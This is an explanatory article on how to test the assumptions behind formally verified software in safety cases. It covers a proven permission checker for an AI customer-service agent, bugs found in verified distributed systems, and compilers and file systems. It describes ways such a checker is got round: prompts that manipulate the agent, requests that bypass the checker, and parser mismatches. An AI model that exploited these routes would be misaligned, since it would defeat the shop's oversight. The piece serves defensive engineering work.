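# Testing the assumptions behind formally verified components in safety cases

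## What does a proof leave to be assumed, and what is a safety case?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program does what its written specification requires. In its strongest form, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof, confirms the result. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and distributed systems, and in 2026 several groups verified software that limits what AI agents may do. Such a proof covers every input the program could receive, which testing cannot do. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and the running system matches that description only if certain assumptions are true. Engineers can test those assumptions, and a safety argument that relies on the proof is only as strong as the reasons for believing them.

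### A proven permission checker

Take an online shop that lets an AI agent handle customer service. The agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as a request to refund 40 dollars on a given order. A customer might write a message that talks the model into a refund it should not make. So the shop puts a permission checker between the model and the payment service. The checker holds the shop's rules: a refund may go only to the customer who placed the order, and a refund above 500 dollars needs a manager's approval. It takes each request and returns "allow" or "deny". The shop's engineers then prove a theorem:

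> The checker approves no forbidden request. (For every request *r* and every state *s* of the shop's records, if check(*r*, *s*) = allow, then the rules permit *r* in *s*.)

The theorem is useful because it has no premise about the model, so it holds even if the model is confused or an attacker controls it. But money can still go to the wrong person unless all of the following are also true.

1. The rules match what the shop meant. If the shop meant 500 dollars per customer and the rule limits each request, the agent can send ten refunds of 499 dollars and the checker will correctly approve them all.
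2. The code that parses requests reads them correctly. Trouble follows if the checker reads 50.00 where the payment service reads 5,000.
3. The records that the checker consults are accurate.
4. Every call passes through the checker.
5. The proof tool accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler turns the checker into machine code that behaves the same way.
6. The processor executes that code as the model of it predicts.

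The same list applies to real checkers of this kind. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved that it allows a call only when the call satisfies the formal policy. They guarantee that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the checker's observations are faithful and every consequential call passes through it. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, the checker stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. In the version where the agent got feedback on its denied calls, a language model acting as judge still flagged 6.5% of the episodes as breaking the benchmark's plain-English policy. The researchers reviewed the 88 flagged episodes and found that some were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that the formal policy left out, or false records of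 customer consent, which came from a second model standing in for the confirmation screen. The omissions and false records are failures of items 1 and 3, and they occurred even though the theorem was true.

Item 1 is easy to get wrong in small ways. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial service that checks agents' tool calls against written rules, and gives examples of faulty rules. One was meant to permit refunds for gold or platinum customers but uses "and" instead of "or", so no customer qualifies. Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100, which is every order. AWS's analysis tool catches both because the fault is visible in the rule itself. Such a tool can't detect a coherent rule that sets the wrong limit. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example of this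 from its own verified checker. The task was to email Alice the public summary of a private report. The original policy required the text to be public and the address to be Alice's, but didn't restrict where the text came from, so any other public text could also be sent to Alice.

Item 4 is an old requirement in computer security. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) restates Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every access to a resource: it must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by whatever it governs, and small enough to verify. A proof of the checker's code meets the last criterion. Whether an agent can bypass the checker or tamper with it depends on how the shop has set up the rest of the system. AWS's service, for instance, covers only the tool traffic that the customer routes through its gateway, so an agent with a second path to the payment service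 could bypass it.

### The conditional form of the guarantee

Write A₁, …, Aₙ for the assumptions and P for the property the shop cares about, that no forbidden refund goes out. What the shop has, once the proof is finished, is

(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → P

and therefore, by contraposition,

¬P → (¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ).

If a forbidden refund goes out, at least one assumption is false. But an assumption can be false without causing a forbidden refund. For example, a parser that garbles dates does no harm as long as no rule mentions dates. When an assumption is false, the proof is no longer a reason to believe P, though P may still happen to be true.

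Careful authors state the conditions under which their results hold. Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues (2020) list three for *Igloo*, a method for verifying distributed systems: the real environment, including libraries and hardware, conforms to their model of it; the components are instantiated correctly; and the verification tools are sound.

The list of assumptions has to be complete. If the shop forgets item 3, a forbidden refund can go out while every listed assumption is true, and whoever investigates will look in the wrong places. A proof assistant helps prevent some omissions, since any hypothesis that the proof uses must appear in the theorem. But people have to identify a network path around the checker themselves, because that path appears nowhere in the mathematics.

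### The trusted base, and what seL4 assumes

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for its conclusion to hold of the real system. Computer scientists usually call it the trusted computing base, or TCB. It has five main parts. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the engineers proved and the conditions under which they claim it. A *boundary shim* is unverified code that connects the verified component to the network, the disk, the operating system or the user. The *environment model* is the formal description of how the component's surroundings behave, which the engineers assume rather than prove. The *toolchain* is the set of programs that check the proof and turn the source code into a running program. It includes the *proof kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. The fifth part is the hardware.

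The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart). A machine-checked proof shows that its C code, about 10,000 lines, behaves as its specification requires. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists the proof's assumptions.

| Part of the trusted base | Permission checker | seL4 |
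|---|---|---|
| Specification | The refund rules | The kernel's specification; users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers |
| Boundary shim | The request parser and the code that forwards approved calls | About 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel; about 1,200 lines of boot code |
| Environment model | Accurate records; no path around the checker | Correct management of caches and address translation; no misbehaving device with direct access to memory |
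| Toolchain | Proof assistant and compiler | The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL; further automated tools for the step from C to machine code |
| Hardware | The processor | A processor that nobody has tampered with, running within its operating conditions |

Some cases fit only loosely. For example, boot code counts as a shim only in a broad sense, because it runs once, before the verified kernel takes over.

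Some of seL4's assumptions need more explanation than a table can give. Certain devices write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers must be verified separately before the proof applies. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could flow. The developers know that this is false, since the model leaves out timing, so they claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. The completeness problem arises even in this unusually careful project. For virtual memory, the developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must satisfy, and they admit that no machine check ensured they found them all.

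A project can shrink its trusted base. On supported processors, and with the right compiler settings, seL4's developers also verify the machine code against the C code, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. However, some of the automated solvers used in that step give less assurance than the proof assistant. Each piece of C code in the kernel has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs, according to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum.

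Some assumptions are more doubtful than others. The seL4 developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly, but they think both are far less likely to cause trouble than the items in the table. Consistent with this, they report no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code. This is the project's own account, and one kernel is a small sample, but the defects are where one would expect them, since the proof guarantees correctness only if its assumptions hold.

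### Safety cases and their legs

Whoever decides whether the shop may switch its agent on needs more than a theorem about one component. Industries such as nuclear power and rail use a safety case for this kind of decision. The British defence standard, as quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts the same definition for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a close variant that ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context.

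A *claim* in such a case is a statement, true or false, about some property of the system. *Evidence* is whatever establishes the facts that support it: test results, field data, a proof. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, of which formal methods are one. For the shop, the smallest useful tree of claims has three lines:

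- **Claim:** the agent makes no refund that the shop's policy forbids.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** the checker approves no request that its rules forbid. *Evidence: the proof.*
  - **Sub-claim 2:** the assumptions of that proof hold in the deployed system. *Evidence: tests, reviews, monitoring.*

The top claim is modest, and a full safety case would need other claims as well. A checker of tool calls does not address harmful content in the agent's messages to the customer. Attacks aimed at producing such content still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel episodes that Sankar and colleagues ran with their checker, compared with 41.0% without it.

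A *leg* is one line of argument and evidence within a safety case. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) treat a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim at a certain level of confidence. In their example of a proof leg, the assumption is that the formal specification captures the informal engineering requirements. They ask in passing how anyone could fail to doubt this.

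### Testing the claim, and testing its premises

Four kinds of test come up repeatedly in work on verified systems. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes or broken properties. *Differential testing* gives two implementations, or a model and an implementation, the same inputs and compares the results. In *negative testing*, the tester deliberately introduces a fault to see whether the specification or the verifier rejects it. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on a 2017 study of three verified distributed systems, recommends negative testing to guard against faults in the tools. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system do what it should not.

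The engineers behind Cedar, the rule language in AWS's service, use the first two together. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that their proofs are about a model in Lean, while customers run separate code in the language Rust. That the Rust code behaves like the model is therefore an assumption, and the team checks it by sending millions of generated requests to both. They fuzz the parser, for which no model exists. Work on the proofs turned up 4 bugs and testing turned up 21 more, one of them in an outside package for reading IP addresses. (The counts do not show that testing is the better method. The Rust code is about nine times the size of the model.)

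Tests can support a proof in two ways. One is to check the whole claim again by a different method. The shop could run thousands of simulated sessions, drawn from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use), and have staff judge every refund. This adds a second leg to the argument beside the proof, a pairing that a former British defence standard suggested. According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, 4,603 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided the test demands are independent and represent real use. Such testing exercises all the assumptions together, including any that nobody wrote down. But it will seldom include rare conditions, and an attacker does not pick inputs from the operational profile. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence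 in Safety Claims*, add that both legs can fail together. Doubt about the specification tends to bring doubt about the oracle, which is how testers decide whether a result was right. If the shop's staff judge refunds by the same mistaken rule that went into the checker, the tests will pass.

The other way is to test the premises, A₁ to Aₙ, one at a time. The shop's engineers can generate requests with strange amounts and duplicated fields, and compare how the checker and the payment service read them. They can switch the checker off and see whether any refund still gets through, or plant a bug in its code and confirm that the proof now fails. They can also test the formal rules against old refund disputes that staff settled before any rule was written. Each test targets conditions that ordinary traffic rarely produces, and a failure shows which part to repair. But a pass supports only one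 premise, and an assumption missing from the list goes untested.

This second approach is assumption-targeted testing. It overlaps with the first, since a failure-free run of realistic sessions, judged against what the shop wanted, is also some evidence that the rules are right. Developers of verified software already do a lot of this testing. For example, seL4 has tests for the machine interfaces whose behaviour its proof assumes, and others that check whether the specified behaviour is what the developers intended. For AI safety cases, the approach is still a proposal rather than established practice, but some of the material for it exists. Shivakumar and colleagues provide a table of the premises that each claim about their checker still needs, and a tester could start from that.

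## What did the study of three verified distributed systems find and recommend?

The most direct evidence about which assumptions fail in practice comes from a study of three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several machines and has to keep working when some of them crash or the network loses messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined each whole system, including the unverified parts, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered.

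### The systems and the search

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, and Verdi, from the University of Washington, each keep several copies (replicas) of a service in sync, so that it looks like a single server to clients even when a machine fails. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft. Chapar, from MIT, is a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. It is meant to provide causal consistency, which means roughly that nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause. IronFleet has about 34,000 lines of code, Verdi 54,000 and Chapar 20,000.

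IronFleet's developers used Dafny, a language whose verifier passes proof obligations to an automated solver. The developers of Verdi and Chapar used Coq, a proof assistant that can translate verified source code into the ordinary programming language OCaml. An OCaml shim connects the translated code to the network and, in Verdi, to the disk.

The researchers (one of whom, Xi Wang, had also worked on Verdi) read the code, specifications and documentation and noted the assumptions behind each system. They then hypothesized what might be missing or wrong, and tested these hypotheses with debuggers, packet sniffers and purpose-built test cases. They also fuzzed the network and the file system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They looked specifically for protocol bugs, in a search that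 took more than eight months. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifiers or the hardware.

### Where the sixteen bugs were

Eleven bugs were in boundary shims, two in specifications and three in verification tools. In the table, the letter in each label indicates the system (V for Verdi, C for Chapar, I for IronFleet), and the last column shows whether PK, the researchers' testing toolkit, detects the bug.

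| Bug | Part | What goes wrong | PK detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Shim | The server decodes a request before all of it has arrived, and crashes | Yes |
| V2 | Shim | A client can slip a second command into a request | Yes |
| V3 | Shim | A crash leaves a half-written log entry, and the server then crashes whenever it tries to recover | Yes |
| V4 | Shim | The server erases its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash loses data | Yes |
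| V5 | Shim | If the snapshot file fails to open, the server carries on as if there were none | Yes |
| V6 | Shim | A replica about 200 requests behind receives a packet too large for its buffer, and crashes | Yes |
| V7 | Shim | With a replica about 2,500 requests behind, the leading server fails to send so large a packet and stops answering clients | Yes |
| V8 | Shim | With a replica over 500,000 requests behind, the leading server runs out of stack memory and crashes | No |
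| C1 | Shim | A duplicated packet overwrites newer data | Yes |
| C2 | Shim | Nothing resends a lost packet, so clients keep reading old data | Yes |
| C3 | Shim | Part of an oversized message stays in a library's buffer and joins the next message | Yes |
| I1 | Specification | Nothing requires each request to take effect exactly once | Yes |
| C4 | Specification | An assertion in a client program is always true | No |
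| I2 | Tools | The build tool reports success when the prover crashes | Yes |
| I3 | Tools | Interrupting the verifier produces a report of no errors | No |
| I4 | Tools | The prover comes with incompatible libraries and cannot start | Yes |

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to stay available. Of the 11, five involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved resource limits. The study found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

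Only bugs I1 and C4 were in the systems' formal specifications and proofs. Most of the others were in code that nobody had proved anything about. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) misreads these results when it describes the bugs as being in the specifications and proofs.

The faulty interface code typically came to a few hundred lines per system, a tiny share of a trusted base that also contains an operating system and a verifier. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that testers should concentrate on this code. However, they mostly looked there, and they acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. The study therefore shows that interface code is a good place to find bugs, but not how many bugs the rest contains. There is still a reason to expect more bugs at the interface. All three teams had written their own shims, which had no outside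 users to expose bugs, whereas an operating system has a great many users.

### Four of the bugs, step by step

Fault V1 involves a partial read in Verdi. Clients send their requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but does not keep them together in messages, so one call to recv, the system call that reads the bytes, may return only part of a request. Verdi's shim made one call and treated the result as the complete request. When it was incomplete, decoding failed with an exception and the server crashed. The remedy is to store the incoming bytes until the whole request has arrived. Short requests usually arrive in one piece, so ordinary use might not reveal the fault for a long time.

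V2 was in the same client-facing code and is more relevant to the online shop with its permission checker. Verdi's shim used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but did not escape or reject them in text that a client supplied. A client could therefore ask for an item whose name contained a line break followed by another command, and the server would carry out both commands. Replies then no longer matched requests, so later reads returned the wrong values. If the shop's request parser had this fault, an agent could get two refunds executed with one approval.

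**C1, the duplicated packet.** Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simpler network protocol that may lose, reorder or duplicate packets. The researchers built the following case, with each client connected to a different server:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name *key*, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
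3. The network delivers A's first update to client C's server a second time.
4. Client C reads "Reply" under *key-effect*, but finds "NA" under *key*.

Client C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which violates causal consistency. In Chapar, each update carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. But the duplicate was an old update whose dependencies the server had already applied, so it passed this check again and overwrote the newer value.

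The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds whenever the communication properties in their formal semantics hold. They suggested giving up UDP, adding acknowledgements, limiting input size, and modelling reordering. The first three change the code to fit the model, while the last changes the model to fit the network. Both kinds of repair make sense because the fault was a mismatch between the code and the model.

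**I1** concerns a guarantee missing from IronFleet's specification, that the server carries out a repeated request only once. If a client sends a request to add one to a counter and gets no reply, it has no way to determine whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. If the server had already carried out the first request, the counter goes up twice. The usual protection is to number each client's requests and ignore repeats. IronFleet's server did this, but to demonstrate the gap in the specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer ignored repeats, and the changed server still passed verification.

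They also confirmed this by combining IronFleet's specification with that of its example application, a counter, and proving a machine-checked lemma that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

IronFleet's developers agreed about the facts but did not consider this a bug. IronFleet promises linearizability, which means that clients see results as if one server had handled the requests one at a time. The developers did not understand this to include carrying out each request exactly once. They said that they had known about the gap and that the application running on top could filter out repeats, and they added a comment to the source code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues count it as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to carry out each request exactly once, and they admit that they did not notice at first that this guarantee was missing.

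Whether to call this a "bug" matters little. The theorem was true and the server behaved well, but anyone who cited the proof as evidence that no payment is made twice would have been wrong, with no easy way to find out. The developers' comment helps such a reader more than a settled definition of "bug" would. The patch has since become a standard illustration, and *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce work on specifications that permit too much.

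**Bug I2** caused IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, to treat a solver crash as a successful verification. NuBuild runs Dafny on each source file, Dafny calls a lower-level verifier named Boogie, and Boogie calls Z3, the solver that does the logical reasoning. NuBuild determined the outcome by searching the text that Dafny printed. Dafny always printed a summary with the number of errors Z3 had found in the program, and it printed a further message if Z3 had crashed. The summary did not count crashes. NuBuild read the summary, recorded no failures and stopped reading, so the code later in the same function that handled the crash message never ran.

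As a result, any program passed whenever Z3 crashed, even one that asserted "false", which no sound verifier can accept. NuBuild then built the executable. The researchers found this because of I4. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Z3 could also crash for temporary reasons, such as a shortage of memory. Since NuBuild could spread the work over a cluster of machines, one faulty machine might have let some files through unverified while the others worked normally. A faster build might have aroused suspicion, but the build didn't become noticeably faster. The developers accepted a patch that changes the order of the two searches.

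### Why the proven protocols held up

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A single programming mistake in a shim can crash a server, but in a verified component, a mistake that violates a proved property survives only if a fault in the specification or the verifier hides it. I1 could hide only mistakes in handling repeated requests. A fault like I2 is much worse because it hides every mistake in the program while Z3 is failing.

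To see whether protocol bugs are common in unverified systems, the researchers reviewed a year of bug reports for four of them: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They kept confirmed reports of functional faults and left out minor ones. They give a total of 555, although the categories in their table add up to 549. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160.

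Comparing the 555 bugs with the 16 would be a mistake, as the researchers say. The unverified systems are bigger, have far more features and users, and come from large teams. Users and developers had also reported the 555 over time, while the researchers found nearly all of the 16 themselves. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objected that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and that what matters is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study has no data on that.

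None of the 11 bugs found in the servers of Verdi and Chapar was in the protocol, but the counts alone are only modest evidence that the proofs helped. In the unverified systems, 58 of the bugs were in communication, recovery, logging or the protocol, all of which Verdi or Chapar also has, and 12 of these 58 were in the protocol. As a rough calculation, if the 11 bugs had come independently from the same mix, the chance that none was a protocol bug would be (46/58)¹¹, or about 8%. The long search aimed at protocol bugs is better evidence because it found none, though three research prototypes are a small sample and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed.

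### The PK toolkit

The researchers turned their methods into a testing toolkit called PK, for "Panacea Kit". It tests what surrounds the verified code, but not the verified code itself.

To test shims, the researchers wrote three small programs and linked them to Verdi's shim in place of the verified code. One checks that messages between servers arrive intact, another does the same for messages between clients and servers, and the third checks that the log is intact after recovery. The verified code relied on all three properties. Leaving out the verified code leaves much less to test, and testers can work out which properties to check from what that code assumes about the shim. The programs also use time limits to catch a server that hangs, although the developers of Verdi and Chapar did not try to prove that their servers keep responding.

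A fuzzer runs alongside these, sitting between the server and the operating system, and needs no change to the server's code. It reorders and duplicates UDP packets, interrupts disk writes partway and returns spurious errors from system calls. An operating system is allowed to do all of this but seldom does, so a shim may work for months despite a wrong assumption. V5 shows why the spurious errors matter. A server that had too many files open during recovery would fail to open its snapshot, proceed as if none existed, and answer clients as though the earlier operations had never happened.

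PK does negative testing of specifications. It makes random changes to Dafny source code, such as altering part of a condition, blocking an update to a data structure or commenting out a statement, and checks whether the result still verifies. The researchers ran it on three functions in IronFleet, where it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a change that disabled the filtering of repeats and still verified.

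These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. A developer must tell the tool which functions to change and how many changes to allow in each, and the researchers already knew where the filtering was. Without such guidance, the search could take a lot of computation. IronFleet describes its behaviour as both a protocol and an implementation, and the verifier checks that they agree, so a change to one usually passes only with a matching change to the other.

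For verification tools, PK contains sanity checks, which are verification runs that ought to fail. These simple checks were enough to expose I2 and I4. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that engineers run them on the machines and installation that do the verifying, at the latest when building the version they will deploy. A check on a developer's laptop would not reveal a broken copy of Z3 in the cluster.

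PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers attribute one of the misses, V8, to implicit resource use. The crash occurred in a function that Coq generated from verified code. The function calls itself once for each log entry that the lagging replica lacks, and each call uses stack memory, which the proof did not consider. Test programs that replace the verified code would presumably never run this function. As a partial solution, the researchers suggest running the verified components under the fuzzer and comparing their memory use with what the developers expect.

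The paper gives no reason for the other two, C4 and I3, but likely reasons can be inferred. C4 was in one of Chapar's example clients, which waits for a post announcing a photo and then should check that the photo is there. The assertion checked the post again instead, so it could never fail. PK's negative testing changes Dafny code, but this client was written in Coq. I3 appears only when somebody interrupts the verifier during a run, which the sanity checks probably did not include.

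The researchers built the PK toolkit after finding the bugs and drew on them in designing it, so a high score was to be expected. The figure of 13 out of 16 therefore does not estimate how many unknown bugs PK would find in a new system. The researchers argue that the approach would work on other verified systems, which is plausible because partial reads and duplicated packets are not limited to Verdi and Chapar, but they did not try it on a fourth system.

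### What the researchers recommend

The researchers first recommend that verification tools be fail-safe, reporting an error whenever anything unexpected happens, such as an exception or a message that the tool cannot interpret. In I2 and I3, the tools instead checked for known signs of failure and reported success when they found none. A tool that required positive proof that the solver had finished would have been safe against both. The researchers also want developers to test verifiers as routinely as other software, with test suites, static analysis and sanity checks. They expect this to get harder as verifiers come to depend on more complicated solvers, on stored results and on clusters of machines.

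For specifications, they propose test cases like those they wrote for the counter, which are small lemmas about what the specification allows or forbids. Ideally, people who did not write the specification should write these tests, and other projects should reuse them. This partly addresses Littlewood and Wright's concern that a mistake in the specification will reappear in the tests, but two people can share a misunderstanding, as the argument over linearizability shows.

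Another way to test a library's specification is to verify an application that uses the library. The proof has to rely on what the specification guarantees, so whoever writes it will notice if something is missing. According to MIT's lecture notes, it would have been difficult to prove a key-value store correct on top of IronFleet because its specification lacked the exactly-once guarantee. This method never tests the top-level specification, which is the one closest to what users want.

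To reduce the amount of unverified code in shims, Fonseca and colleagues call for verified communication libraries that many projects could share, since 5 of the 11 shim bugs were in communication. They also want proofs to cover memory use and responsiveness, although they think it is unclear how to do this for the resources of a distributed system. Where a shim has to remain unverified, they recommend that developers formally specify what the verified code expects of it, so that testers know exactly what to check. According to the MIT notes, developers can also choose where verified code ends and the shim begins, and a shim with a narrow interface needs simpler assumptions.

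Finally, they recommend reusable and well-documented shims. One example is DistributedComponents' *Verdi Runtime*, an OCaml library whose repository dates from January 2017. It includes several shims, each documented with the kind of network that the system's proof must have assumed. One uses TCP and is for systems proved correct with ordered messages, while others use UDP and are for systems proved correct with unordered messages. An engineer can then choose a shim that matches the theorem's assumptions, a match that Chapar lacked in C1.

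Reused code gets more users and more testing, but reuse also spreads any remaining faults. C3 came from an OCaml library function that Chapar used to send messages. When a message was too large for a UDP packet, sending failed, but the first part of the message stayed in the library's buffer and could combine with later messages to form a well-formed packet with the wrong contents. The function's documentation did not mention this. The OCaml developers confirmed the problem and began discussing fixes, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that other verified systems that use the same library may also have it.

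## Do other verified systems fail in the same places?

Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in their 2017 study were in boundary shims, but that is where they mostly looked. Others have since tested verified systems with different tools and aims, and one earlier team specifically tested the verified part of a compiler. Most of the faults these other teams found in running code were also outside the proofs. But faulty specifications were more common than in the 2017 study, and in several cases it was unclear what the proof covered until something went wrong.

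### A compiler tested where its proof applies

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ten others. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers that the compiled versions printed at the end. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

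Researchers found six bugs in CompCert that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads the C program and works out the types of its expressions. For example, CompCert evaluated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true. The proof did not cover the front end at the time, but the main developer later extended it to do so.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One field in a PowerPC instruction holds only 16 bits, but the model had no such limit, so CompCert could put too large a number in it. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected such instructions, as the developers had assumed it would.

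Csmith is aimed mainly at the middle end, where a compiler optimizes the program. The researchers ensured that every generated program would pass the parser and type checker, and they tuned 80 probabilities by hand to stress the optimizers. In GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle end and none were in the front end. In CompCert, whose middle end is verified, they found no middle-end bugs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six CPU-years of testing.

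This is better evidence for the value of a proof than the search for protocol bugs in the three distributed systems, because the same tool found many faults in the corresponding part of other compilers. The evidence is limited, though, because GCC is a much larger compiler than CompCert, with more optimizations to get wrong. Csmith also generated no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the result does not extend to programs that use them.

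Csmith found faults in later versions of CompCert. A reply from CompCert's side to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes "nasty missing cases" in versions 2.0 and 2.1, which added 64-bit integers. On some programs, the back end, which generates the final code, stopped with an internal error. This doesn't contradict CompCert's theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code, so verified code can contain a fault without violating anything that was proved.

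### A file system that lost data

FSCQ is a file system with a proof that it keeps saved data through a crash. CrashMonkey, a tool from 2018, tests file systems for this property. It runs a short series of file operations, simulates a crash just after a request to save data, and restarts the file system to see whether the data are there. A companion tool, Ace, generates every series of operations within set limits.

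A set of 300 tests, each built around a single operation, exposed a fault in FSCQ. In the failing test, a program writes 4 kilobytes to a file and saves them. It then adds 4 more and calls fdatasync, which should return only when the new data are safely on disk. The system then crashes, and afterwards the file is 4 kilobytes long instead of 8. The cause was an optimization in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C, and the developers patched it.

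CrashMonkey's developers ran the same 300 tests on Yxv6, another verified file system, and reported no faults in it. This is weak evidence for Yxv6's proof, because they also found nothing new in ext4 and xfs, two established file systems without proofs, after about 254,000 tests. They found ten new bugs across Btrfs and F2FS, which also have no proofs, using 3.37 million tests on each.

### Two fuzzing campaigns on code written by AI agents

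In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger had another AI agent attack lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105,823,818 executions, with tools that detect memory errors. It found two faults, but neither was a memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

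The first was in the Lean runtime, a library of C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculates this in 64-bit arithmetic, where totals wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible *n*,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, and the program then reads the file into that space and past its end. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file whose contents are listed as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long can trigger it. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to then.

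The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser reads the size stated in a ZIP file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A tiny file whose header states a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash, a denial of service. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

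The clean result for the rest of lean-zip is less informative than 105 million executions might suggest. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean also prevents most memory errors even in unverified code, and the testing agent credited Lean's type system for their absence here.

A similar fuzzing campaign found no faults. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an AI agent write and verify an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The agent used Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, and finished within 30 minutes. A translator turned the verified part into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent wrote only 88 more lines, without proofs, to connect it to the outside world. The interpreter never crashed or hung in 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million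 inputs.

This fits the idea that faults occur mostly at the boundary, since there was hardly any boundary to test. But the fuzzer would have missed an error such as adding two numbers wrongly, because it would not crash the interpreter. The interpreter also passed 265 tests of its results, but language models wrote both the tests and the specification, so the two could share a misreading of the RISC-V manual. An independently written test suite would have been more convincing, and one such suite found a fault in another verified RISC-V project.

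### SP1 Hypercube and the hypothesis that hid a bug

SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs a RISC-V program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so other people can check the result without repeating the run. A set of equations for each instruction determines which steps the certificate may contain. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the equations for 62 instructions against the official RISC-V specification.

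In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton (2026) reports that the foundation's team ran the standard RISC-V tests on SP1, which passed 62 of 64. One failed test covered an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. The other covered JALR, which was on the announced list of verified instructions.

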